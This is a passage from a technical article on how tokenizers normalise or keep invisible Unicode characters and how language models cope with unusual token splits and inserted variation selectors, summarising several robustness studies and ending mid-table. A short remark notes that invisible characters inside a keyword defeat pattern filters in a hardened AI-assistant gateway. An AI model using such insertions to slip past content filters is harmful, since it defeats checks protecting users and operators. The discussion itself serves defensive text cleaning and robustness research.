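This rule selects characters by Unicode category, so it doesn't match the default-ignorable property exactly. It deletes the Arabic sign that encloses a verse number in the Quran, which is visible, because that sign is a format character. It doesn't delete variation selectors, because they are nonspacing marks. BERT's "uncased" versions, which lowercase all text, delete those marks later, when they strip accents. The "cased" versions skip that step, so a variation selector stays inside the word and can turn the whole word into the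 unknown token.

XGLM's tokenizer uses SentencePiece, a Google software library that trains and runs tokenizers. By default, SentencePiece applies NFKC and some extra replacements, one of which turns the zero-width space into an ordinary space. If XGLM follows the default, as its NFKC entry suggests, then "window" with a zero-width space inside becomes "win dow", which the tokenizer treats as two separate words. *TokSuite* puts deletion and replacement in a single category, although only deletion restores the original word.

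The same rule could explain why six invisible characters added no tokens in T5 and Flan-T5. Both models use SentencePiece, and in that test each character stood directly before a space. SentencePiece normally collapses consecutive spaces into one, so it would have merged a replacement space with the existing one.

SentencePiece lets developers turn normalization off. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 have SentencePiece-style tokenizers that apply no Unicode normalization and keep zero-width characters.

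### Why most tokenizers keep them

A tokenizer is lossless if decoding its tokens always returns the original string *s*:

decode(encode(s)) = s

If the tokenizer first applies a normalization step *N* that changes the text, the best it can return is

decode(encode(s)) = N(s)

When *N* deletes zero-width spaces, both copies of "window" produce the same tokens, and nothing in those tokens indicates which copy the user sent.

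The loss also affects what the model can write. If a tokenizer deletes the zero-width non-joiner, the model never sees the character in training and has no token for it, so its Persian text will lack the character wherever correct spelling requires it. This mattered little for BERT, which people mostly used to classify or search text, but it matters more for a chatbot, which has to write Persian, quote documents and edit code. *TokSuite* notes the same trade-off in XGLM, where NFKC helps the model handle decorative letters, such as letters in circles, but also prevents it from reproducing them.

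The two tokenizers that don't keep zero-width characters also replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space. Python uses indentation to group lines, so a model with such a tokenizer can't reliably read or write Python. Designers who want a model to handle code therefore have good reason to avoid this cleaning.

Leaving text unnormalized can also create duplicate tokens. A vocabulary can contain two tokens that both look like "é", one for the single character and one for the letter with a separate accent, and the model has to learn each of them. NFC normalization, which Qwen 3 and Aya use, avoids this duplication. It isn't strictly lossless, because it may change the bytes the user sent, but the text should look and behave the same. It also changes little in practice, since much existing text is already in NFC.

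### Whether the software applies the specified normalization

A tokenizer's published files specify its normalization, but the inference engine, the program that runs the model, has to carry it out. vLLM, an engine for servers, by default loads the model's tokenizer through Hugging Face software, which reads the normalization rules along with the vocabulary. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, has its own tokenizer code, so developers have to reproduce each model's rules there. An omission is easy to overlook because plain English consists almost entirely of ASCII characters, which all four Unicode normalization forms leave unchanged. A test in English would therefore produce the right tokens even if the engine skipped normalization.

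A better test uses a string that normalization changes. For Qwen 3, a developer could enter "A" with a combining ring and then the single character "Å". If the engine applies NFC, both inputs produce the same token numbers. For mBERT, the equivalent test is "window" with and without a zero-width space. An engine that skips BERT's cleaning function would give the model a sequence it never received in training. The table above describes each tokenizer as its developer published it, and an engine may not match that description.

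### Cleaning the text before the tokenizer

Most tokenizers keep invisible characters, so developers who want them removed have to do it in the application, usually before passing the text to the tokenizer. The application should delete these characters before normalizing the text. If it applies NFC first, a zero-width space between an "e" and a combining accent prevents NFC from joining them, and deleting the space afterwards leaves two separate characters.

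The internet standards body IETF settled on this order long ago in stringprep, its procedure for preparing text such as internationalized domain names. An early draft has separate stages for mapping, normalization and prohibited characters. The mapping stage comes first and includes a list of characters "commonly mapped to nothing", which means they are deleted.

The simplest policy is to delete every character on a fixed list. The default-ignorable property is a better basis for that list than the format category, because it includes variation selectors and leaves out the visible Arabic signs. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Identifiers and Syntax* (UAX #31, 2025) recommends removing all default-ignorable characters from general-purpose identifiers unless a use requires them, as emoji do. Identifiers rarely need invisible characters, and two names that look identical but contain different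 characters are a security problem.

A second policy keeps invisible characters where they have a legitimate function and deletes them elsewhere. UAX #31 once included rules that checked the two joiners based on their neighbouring characters. The Unicode Consortium has since moved these checks to its security standard, UTS #39, whose General Security Profile excludes all default-ignorable characters unless a developer explicitly allows them.

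The third policy is to reject the text and record why. This suits fields such as account names, where the sender can try again. It works badly for ordinary messages, because it would reject correctly spelled Persian words that contain the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character.

Before enforcing a character filter, developers could log what it would block and check how much of that is ordinary Persian or emoji. The log should record code points as text, such as "U+200B", because a raw copy of the character would be invisible there too. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a similar split between warning and enforcement in a security-hardened version of OpenClaw, a program that connects a personal AI assistant to chat services and language models. One version only warns about policy violations, and the other enforces the policies. The software also records events in a log designed to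 reveal tampering.

Metere's program also has a thin layer of keyword and pattern filters. Cleaning has to come before any such filter, because an invisible character inside a keyword changes the string the filter compares.

### What deletion breaks

In Persian, deleting a non-joiner can turn one word into another. The word for "a letter", *nāme-i*, consists of these code points:

U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 **U+200C** U+0627 U+06CC

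BERT's cleaning function deletes the non-joiner (U+200C), and the six letters that remain are a common spelling of *nāmhā-ye*, "names of". The spelling no longer distinguishes the two words, but a human reader can often tell from context which one the writer meant, and a model may be able to as well.

Removing invisible characters can also change the meaning of emoji. The rainbow flag is encoded as a white flag, a variation selector, a zero-width joiner and a rainbow. Deleting the two invisible characters leaves a separate rainbow and a white flag, which on its own usually stands for surrender. The flag of England is encoded as a black flag followed by invisible "tag" characters that spell out a region code, so deleting the tags leaves a plain black flag.

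In Indic scripts, the damage from removing invisible characters is usually to the spelling. Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, writes the "Śrī" in the country's name with a conjunct, which fuses two consonants. Unlike Devanagari, modern Sinhala normally needs a zero-width joiner to form it. If a program deletes the joiner, the consonants appear separately, with a visible sign cancelling the first one's vowel. A Sinhala reader would probably still recognise the word, but it would look misspelled.

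Code and data often have to stay exactly as they are. A program that removes zero-width spaces from a file might contain an instruction to replace "X" with nothing, where X is a literal zero-width space. If the cleaning step deletes X, the instruction no longer removes anything. A programmer might also ask a chatbot why two strings that look identical don't match. If the cause is a stray invisible character, the cleaning step deletes it before the model receives the strings. Deleting characters also makes digital signatures and checksums fail, because they depend on every byte.

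The Unicode Consortium recommends that programming languages allow left-to-right and right-to-left marks between the elements of a program, where the marks must not affect what the program does. It also says that comments and strings should be able to contain them freely.

### Context rules and their limits

Defenders of cleaning can reply that most of these examples follow predictable patterns, so a filter doesn't have to delete everything. For example, it could apply four rules:

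1. Keep a zero-width non-joiner between two Arabic-script letters that would otherwise connect.
2. Keep either joiner after a virama or its equivalent, if a consonant of the same script follows.
3. Keep joiners, variation selectors and tags in the sequences that Unicode lists as valid.
4. Delete every other default-ignorable character.

The next table compares this filter with one that deletes all default-ignorable characters:

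| Input | Delete all | Context rules |
|---|---|---|
| "window" with a zero-width space | repaired | repaired |
| Persian "a letter" | becomes "names of" | preserved |
| Rainbow flag | white flag and rainbow | preserved |
| Sinhala "Śrī" | misspelled | preserved |
| Persian "wolf" with a stray non-joiner after the first letter | repaired | still split |
| Thai text with zero-width spaces between words | spaces lost | spaces lost |
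| Code with a literal zero-width space | broken | broken |

The rules work well for English because no English word needs a zero-width character between two letters, so a filter can delete one there without harming the text. The rules also work well for variation selectors, because a selector outside the listed combinations doesn't affect display.

The filter misses some misplaced non-joiners in Persian. In *gorg*, "wolf", the first letter normally connects to the second, so a non-joiner between them satisfies the first rule even though the spelling is wrong. The filter keeps it, and the tokenizer still splits the word. Catching the mistake would require a dictionary, and dictionaries lack many names and new words. The rules therefore protect Persian users less than English users, even though Persian texts are more likely to contain stray non-joiners.

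The zero-width space poses a similar problem in Thai. A fifth rule could allow it between Thai letters, but it belongs only between words. Thai doesn't put ordinary spaces between words, so the filter would have to find the word boundaries itself to determine which zero-width spaces to keep.

The lists of valid sequences also go out of date. New versions of Unicode often add emoji that use joiners, and a filter with an old list would break those emoji. The rules do not affect homoglyphs, which are visible characters. The Unicode Consortium points out that identifiers can still be spoofed even after a program excludes every default-ignorable character.

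An application can't tell from the neighbouring characters whether an invisible character belongs in code, because a literal zero-width space may be a mistake or the whole purpose of the line. It could leave the text alone and mark the character instead. The Unicode Consortium describes a "Show Hidden" mode, in which software draws a visible sign for characters that normally have none. An application for programmers could similarly list the position and code point of each invisible character next to the code, and the user or the model could then decide whether it belongs there.

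## How models read words in unfamiliar token splits

An invisible character inside "lower" adds a noise token and leaves the word's own letters split into different tokens. Researchers have studied the effect of the different split by giving models the same pieces without the inserted character, so that the text is identical to the ordinary word and only the token IDs differ. In English, instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to answer requests, usually keep most of their accuracy on this input. They seem to do this by reassembling the word in their early layers.

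### Counting the possible splits

The canonical tokenization of a string is the one token sequence that a tokenizer normally produces for it. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that decodes to the same string is a non-canonical tokenization. A word of *n* characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and a split either cuts at a gap or doesn't. If the vocabulary contained every possible piece, the number of splits would be

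2ⁿ⁻¹

which is 16 for "lower" and 512 for a ten-letter word.

Real vocabularies lack many of those pieces. Suppose one contains the five single letters of "lower" and also "lo", "low", "er", "wer" and "lower". The splits are easiest to count from the end of the word:

| Letters left | Possible next tokens | Number of splits |
|---|---|---|
| r | r | 1 |
| er | e, er | 2 |
| wer | w, wer | 3 |
| ower | o | 3 |
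| lower | l, lo, low, lower | 9 |

"wer" has three splits, because it can be a single token or "w" followed by either of the two splits of "er". The whole word, "lower", has nine splits, one canonical and eight non-canonical. One of the non-canonical splits is "low" and "er", the same pieces that would be on either side of an invisible character inserted after the "w".

A tokenizer never produces these splits from ordinary text, so researchers bypass it and enter the token numbers themselves. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, point out that the splits can also arise in practice, because developers sometimes remove or replace vocabulary entries after training a model, which changes how the same text is split.

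### The "Broken Tokens?" experiments

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models, without extra training, on 20 English benchmarks, eleven multiple-choice and nine short-answer. The models received each question in its canonical tokenization, in a random split and in single characters.

The researchers' program builds a random split one piece at a time, weighting each possible piece by the number of ways to split the rest of the word. This makes every split equally likely. With the toy vocabulary above, "lower" has nine splits, and the program would choose "l" or "lo" as the first piece with probability 3/9 each, "low" with probability 2/9, and the whole word with probability 1/9.

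The table shows the share of their normal score that the models retained, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored higher on normal input also retained more of their performance, although three models are too few to establish a rule. The researchers also varied how finely the tokenizer split the text by making it skip each merge with a fixed probability. Finer splits generally led to lower scores.

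The averages combine benchmarks with very different losses. With text split into single characters, Qwen lost 3.6 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 26.6 points on Winograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

Retention also makes poor results on multiple-choice tests look better than they are, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. OLMo's score on ARC-Easy fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, a retention of 43%. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so OLMo's margin over guessing fell from 60.4 points to 11.4, only 19% of what it had been. Subtracting the guessing rate makes little difference for Qwen, because its score stayed above 90%.

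All three models retained more of their scores on the short-answer benchmarks than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer answers help because models write in canonical tokens even after an oddly split question, so a growing share of the text they are working from is familiar. Ghosh and Jyothi describe the opposite pattern in their own benchmarks, with short answers more sensitive, but their figures are mixed. When text was split into single characters, Gemma-3-12B lost about 17% of its score on their two short-answer tests and 23% on their four multiple-choice tests. The particular tests may matter more than the answer format.

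### Tasks on which another split helps

Zheng and colleagues also built four tasks on which they expected a different split to help, and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them:

| Task | Split | Canonical score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words whose initials form an acronym | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of some code | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
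| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Digits grouped from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The arithmetic result is explained by how the digits are grouped. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991, 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079, 913, so the tokens match the billions, millions, thousands and units, as in 8,492,079,913.

For the other three tasks, the researchers think single characters give the model more direct access to spelling. But this access doesn't always help. CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, asks models to manipulate letters and words, and Llama's score on it fell from 68.0 to 52.7 with single characters.

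### Other languages, and the effect of length

English is probably a favourable case, because it is so common in the text that tokenizers and models learn from. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six benchmarks. The table shows the average relative accuracy drop:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
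| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's drop with random splits is about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, though the benchmarks differ. English scores fell comparatively little in all three models, while Basque scores, for example, fell more in Qwen and Gemma. A language's share of the vocabulary and of the training text could both contribute, but Ghosh and Jyothi note that their study can't separate such causes. Losses outside English can also be small. Qwen-2.5 lost 3.6 and 2.0 points when Zheng and colleagues split two Chinese benchmarks into single characters.

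A finer split is also a longer one, so the extra length might cause the damage. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this on one benchmark by using only non-canonical splits within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the cuts matters in its own right. (Training on varied splits reduces the loss, according to both their study and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026).)

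### Why base models produce nonsense

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually begin turning it into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good answers. Zheng and colleagues compared models before and after this stage by giving them requests split into single characters. The base models wrote strings such as "haviin gauests at your hoome", and at most 32% of their words were in a list of 10,000 common English words. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and later training stages added less.

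To find out which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, in several ways and then repeated the test:

| Fine-tuning | Answers to requests in single characters |
|---|---|
| Standard | 79% of words in the list |
| Model also learns to predict the request | Still coherent |
| "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of the chat markers | Still coherent |
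| Nothing between request and answer | 7% of words in the list |
| Chat markers around two halves of an answer, with no request | 18% of words in the list |

Robustness therefore required both a real request and a clear marker between the request and the answer. According to Zheng and colleagues, this is because base and instruction-tuned models both understand the oddly split words but treat them as misspellings. A base model then continues the text with more misspellings, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

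They tested the two parts of this explanation separately on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked to repeat a word with any typos corrected, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. This is good evidence that the base model recognises the words. They then showed each model a correctly spelled word in single characters next to a real misspelling in normal tokens, such as "farmer" and "farme", and asked which was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

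The second test is weaker evidence. A model would score about 50% if it read both words as misspelled, but also if it couldn't do the task at all. A score for the same question with both words in normal tokens would distinguish the two cases, but the paper doesn't give one.

Another possible explanation is that base models copy the token format of their input. After a long run of single-letter tokens, the most likely continuation may be more single-letter tokens, and a model that has rarely written words letter by letter would make mistakes. Counting the single-letter tokens in the base models' output would help test this. The fine-tuning experiments used only one small model, one dataset and one random seed. But under either explanation, a base model's garbled output is a poor measure of how much of the input it understood.

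### How a model puts the pieces together

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, the model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called a hidden state, and every layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. When a word is split into several tokens, the last token's hidden state is therefore the first that can combine information from all of them.

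Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, who found early-layer neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally one token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". To test whether the model had reassembled the word, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with every row of the embedding table. They counted the word as recovered if the closest row was the one for the original word. In Llama 2 7B, recovery peaked at just over 80% in layer 15, and 93.2% of the words were recovered in at least one layer.

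The researchers then deleted the feed-forward updates that pointed to the full word, which affected about 5% of layers. Recovery dropped from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little effect. They also asked the model for the capitals of countries:

| Country name | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Intact | 95% |
| Split in two | 88% |
| Split in two, random updates deleted | 74% |
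| Split in two, updates for the country's name deleted | 41% |

The model evidently uses the reassembled word to answer the question.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward network. Llama 2 7B reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece. The researchers copied the attention output at "or" in one early layer from the successful run into the failed one. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, measured by how closely the result resembled the successful word.

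They then used pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested.

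The two studies differ on what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the network's output up from zero and saw a smooth improvement, which they take as evidence that the network does not look up a stored entry. The two views may be close, since Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and allow a word to combine several vectors.

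Some splits work much better than others. Busigin and Pinter found that splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" leads to nearly the same predictions as the word's normal token. When the split is "advance" and "d", the model instead predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Words split into more pieces also take more layers to process. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6.

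Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied text split entirely into single characters. Their recovery score is the share of the original tokens that appear among the five closest matches for any hidden state in a layer. These are the results on ARC-Easy, with the best layer's recovery score:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Change with single characters | Recovery score |
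|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Qwen had the lowest recovery score and also lost the least accuracy, so the score is a poor way to compare different model families. Stronger evidence comes from removing the recovered words. If *h* is the hidden state of one of a word's characters and *w* is a vector that represents the word, the researchers replaced *h* with

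h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

where ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far *h* points in the direction of *w*. Doing this from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, while starting in later layers made little difference. Blocking attention between the characters of the same word had a similar effect, and it also lowered the recovery scores.

Within a model family, larger models handle unfamiliar splits better. On ARC-Easy, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 24.5 points, the 3-billion model lost 6.7 and the 7-billion model lost 2.3. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the largest current models may do better still.

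In all of these tests, the pieces of a word are next to each other. An inserted invisible character puts a noise token between them, so the model has to attend past that token and leave it out of the word. The closest comparison is a test in which Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or added a letter. Llama 2 7B recovered the original word about 40% of the time in the best layer, half the rate for clean splits. An invisible character leaves every letter in order, so it may be easier to handle than a typo, but this test doesn't measure that.

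### Rarely trained tokens

To reassemble a split word, a model needs useful vectors for the pieces. The token "or" is common, so its vector is well trained even if the model has rarely seen it after "err". A different failure occurs when the token itself is rare, because training has hardly changed its vector from the random starting values.

During training, the correction to row *i* of the embedding table is based on the sum

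∂L/∂E[i] = Σ ∂L/∂xⱼ, over all positions *j* that hold token *i*

where *L* measures the model's prediction error and xⱼ is the input vector at position *j*. If token *i* never occurs, the sum is zero, and the row learns nothing from the text. Many models also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks values towards zero, so a row without corrections can fade away.

Some models use the same table for input and output, so training also corrects its rows whenever the model predicts a token. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports a survey of 291 openly available models, and the results fit this explanation. Of the 190 models with separate tables, 67 had at least one nearly zero input vector for a token that can occur in practice. None of the 101 models with a shared table did. Standard benchmarks rarely reveal the problem because their questions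 seldom contain such tokens.

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", apparently a Reddit username, which was a single token in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When asked to repeat it, one GPT-3 model answered "Distribute". *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which presents automated methods for finding glitch tokens, notes that developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. A string can therefore be common enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training text.

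Splitting a glitch token differently can correct a model's response to it. A GPT-3 model gave an answer about curry when asked about "TheNitrome", which was a single token, but correctly described a game studio when the question had a space after "The". *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a fix of this kind that leaves the model unchanged.

Inserting an invisible character can cause both problems at once if one of the resulting pieces is a leftover from tokenizer training, such as "safeguar". *LiteToken* (2026) describes a way to remove these leftovers from a vocabulary. In tests with misspelled or unusual words, the modified models were better at correcting the errors and at answering questions despite them.

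### Whether invisible characters have poorly trained tokens

No published work seems to measure how well trained the tokens for invisible characters are. The token counts in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* don't measure this. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) has a category for tokens containing only non-letter characters, and *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that most under-trained tokens in two coding models were non-Latin words or characters. Both categories are too broad to show how well trained the tokens for invisible characters are.

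The answer probably differs from one character to another:

- The zero-width non-joiner is frequent in Persian, and the zero-width joiner in emoji. If a model has a token for either and trained on plenty of such text, the token should be well trained.
- A byte-level tokenizer may split the zero-width space into a token for E2 80, the bytes it shares with dashes and curly quotation marks, and one for 8B. Those common characters usually have complete tokens of their own, so the two-byte token would appear only in rarer ones.
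- Variation selectors 17 to 256 start with the byte F3. In that part of Unicode, the only other characters are the invisible tags used in a few flag emoji and a range reserved for private use. The token for F3 is therefore likely to be rare in training text.

Anyone with access to a model's weights could check whether its token for the zero-width space is under-trained. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 3 models, the vectors of unused tokens are more similar to each other than the vectors of ordinary tokens are. If the zero-width space's vector closely resembles those of known unused tokens, it is probably under-trained too. Asking the model to copy a string containing the character would then show whether the under-training affects the model's behaviour.

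## Accuracy when invisible characters run through a whole text

Instruction-tuned models usually cope well when a familiar word is split into unfamiliar pieces, but many do much worse when invisible characters also separate the pieces. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three variation selectors after every character of a text, including spaces, and measured how many problems models could still solve. With one selector per character, accuracy ranged from 88.5% for the best model to 0.5% for the smallest.

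Their study covers mathematics and code generation, and the figures here come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Every answer is a whole number and the problems aren't multiple choice, so guessing rarely succeeds. The models received a short instruction in ordinary text and then the altered problem. The researchers' program picked each selector at random from all 256.

One problem is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half as much white. If each selector takes three tokens, adding three selectors per character lengthens this two-sentence problem from about 26 tokens to 1,040 without changing how it looks on screen.

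### Scores with one, two and three selectors

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved:

| Model | Clean text | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
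| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.5 | 11.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

"Thinking" means the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The two DeepSeek entries are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with thinking (Reasoner) and without (Chat).

All eight models score within six points of each other on clean text, so a standard benchmark would not show how differently they react to invisible characters. With one selector per character, accuracy falls in relative terms by 6% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 89% for Llama-3.1-70B.

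Thinking helps only if the model can still read a fair amount of the text. With three selectors per character, thinking more than doubles DeepSeek's score, but Qwen3-30B solves almost nothing with or without it.

The comparison between model families is slightly flawed because the instruction before the problem was in English for Llama and in Chinese for the other models. The instruction mostly concerned the format of the answer, so the difference in language probably explains little of the gap.

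### Fragmentation and noise

The selectors both fragment the words and add noise tokens. To see how much of the damage comes from fragmentation alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models the clean text with each character as a separate token. The next table compares this with the results for one selector per character, with all Qwen models in non-thinking mode:

| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | One selector per character |
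|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 91.5 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 10.0 |

(The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which some clean scores were slightly different. The largest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 77.4% there.)

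For Llama-3.1-70B, the total loss divides into two parts:

93.6 − 10.0 = (93.6 − 88.3) + (88.3 − 10.0) = 5.3 + 78.3

Fragmentation alone therefore accounts for about 6% of the loss. For Qwen3-30B, it accounts for 2.7 of the 50.7 points lost, or about 5%. Accuracy fell even less with a milder split, in which the researchers cut each word once at a random point and tokenized the two halves normally. Qwen3-30B scored 93.5% and Llama-3.1-70B 93.2%, both within a point of their normal scores.

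This subtraction doesn't prove that noise would be just as harmful on its own. A model has to connect a word's characters to reassemble it, and the selectors put extra tokens between them, so fragmentation and noise may make each other worse. A test with selectors only between words would help separate the two effects, because it would add noise but leave most words whole. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar design for visible noise. It compares typos, which can break a word into unusual fragments, with fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt but leave the original words' tokens intact.

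Fragmentation also lowers accuracy more in some models than in others. Qwen3-1.7B lost 26.7 points when it received single characters, before any noise was added. Yang and colleagues found that splitting clean text into characters reduced Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 83.5% to 25.1%, about the same as guessing.

### Model size

Larger Qwen3 models were generally more robust than smaller ones. The two smallest models scored almost zero, and the largest scored best. Zhuo and colleagues describe this trend as consistent, but with one selector per character, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 11.7%, below the 8-billion and 4-billion models.

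The 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models scored about the same on reading single characters, at 91.5% and 93.0%. On text with inserted selectors, the larger model scored more than four times as high. Reading fragmented words and ignoring noise therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The 14-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters for every token but did much worse. The total number of parameters may matter more here than the number used per token, but the models could also differ in their training.

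### Typos and shuffled letters

A February 2026 revision of the study adds two kinds of visible damage, typos and shuffled letters. To create typos, a program deleted a letter, replaced a character, swapped two neighbouring characters and inserted a random letter in each selected word. For shuffling, it put the letters of each selected word in random order.

| Change to the text | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
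|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 30% of words | 74.8 | 48.2 | 62.5 |
| Typos in 70% of words | 45.7 | 12.2 | 23.7 |
| Typos in every word | 16.0 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| One selector per character | 88.5 | 43.4 | 10.0 |

(Qwen3-30B is in non-thinking mode, and the percentages count only words of three or more letters.)

Llama handled typos better than Qwen at every level but did far worse with invisible characters. A developer therefore can't use a typo test to estimate how a model will handle invisible characters. For all three models, typos in every word lowered accuracy more than one selector per character did, probably because typos destroy some of the original letters while selectors leave all of them in order.

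When the program shuffled the letters of every word, Qwen3-30B solved 40.7% of the problems, close to its 43.4% with one selector per character. A person would find the shuffled text almost unreadable and wouldn't notice the selectors at all, so how hard a text looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

### Why the choice of character matters

In another experiment, Zhuo and colleagues drew the selectors from smaller sets. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when every insertion was the same selector and 2.2% when the program drew from all 256. They don't say how many selectors they inserted for this comparison, but it was probably three per character, since the full set produced similar scores at that number in their main experiment.

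Their explanation is that varied noise is harder for a model to recognise as a pattern. The number of tokens could also contribute, because the tokenizer may have a shorter encoding for a selector common in emoji. A text that repeats such a selector could therefore have fewer tokens than a text with a random mixture, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of variety.

The stray characters that copying leaves in ordinary text are often all of one kind, such as the zero-width space, so even a large number of them may lower accuracy less than the main experiment suggests.

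The researchers also replaced the selectors with a visible capital "A". Qwen3-30B scored only 3.2% with one "A" after every character, which was lower than its score with two, even though two add more noise. This happens because the tokenizer often puts the inserted "A" in the same token as a neighbouring character. Combinations with "A" are common in ordinary text, unlike combinations of a letter and a variation selector.

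The word "lower", for example, might be split like this (the exact tokens depend on the vocabulary):

| Inserted after each letter | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| A variation selector, V | l, V, o, V, w, V, e, V, r, V |
| One "A" | l, Ao, Aw, Ae, Ar, A |
| Two "A"s | l, AA, o, AA, w, AA, e, AA, r, AA |

With one inserted "A", most of the original letters no longer have their own tokens, so the model has to recover the "o" from "Ao" and the "w" from "Aw". With two, the "A"s can merge with each other, and the original letters keep their own tokens. To test this explanation, Zhuo and colleagues forced the tokenizer to make every character a separate token, and the unusually low score for a single "A" disappeared.

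The difference depends only on whether the noise gets its own tokens. The visibility of "A" can't explain it, because the model receives only tokens.

### Longer texts

GSM8K problems are short. To test longer texts without making the maths harder, the researchers put an irrelevant story before each problem, about a player of an arcade game whom the staff ask to solve it. The three versions of the story have about 50, 90 and 210 words. These are the scores of Qwen3-30B without thinking:

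| Story | 1 selector per character | 2 per character | Typos in 30% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 4.7 | 48.2 |
| About 50 words | 37.0 | 4.1 | 58.2 |
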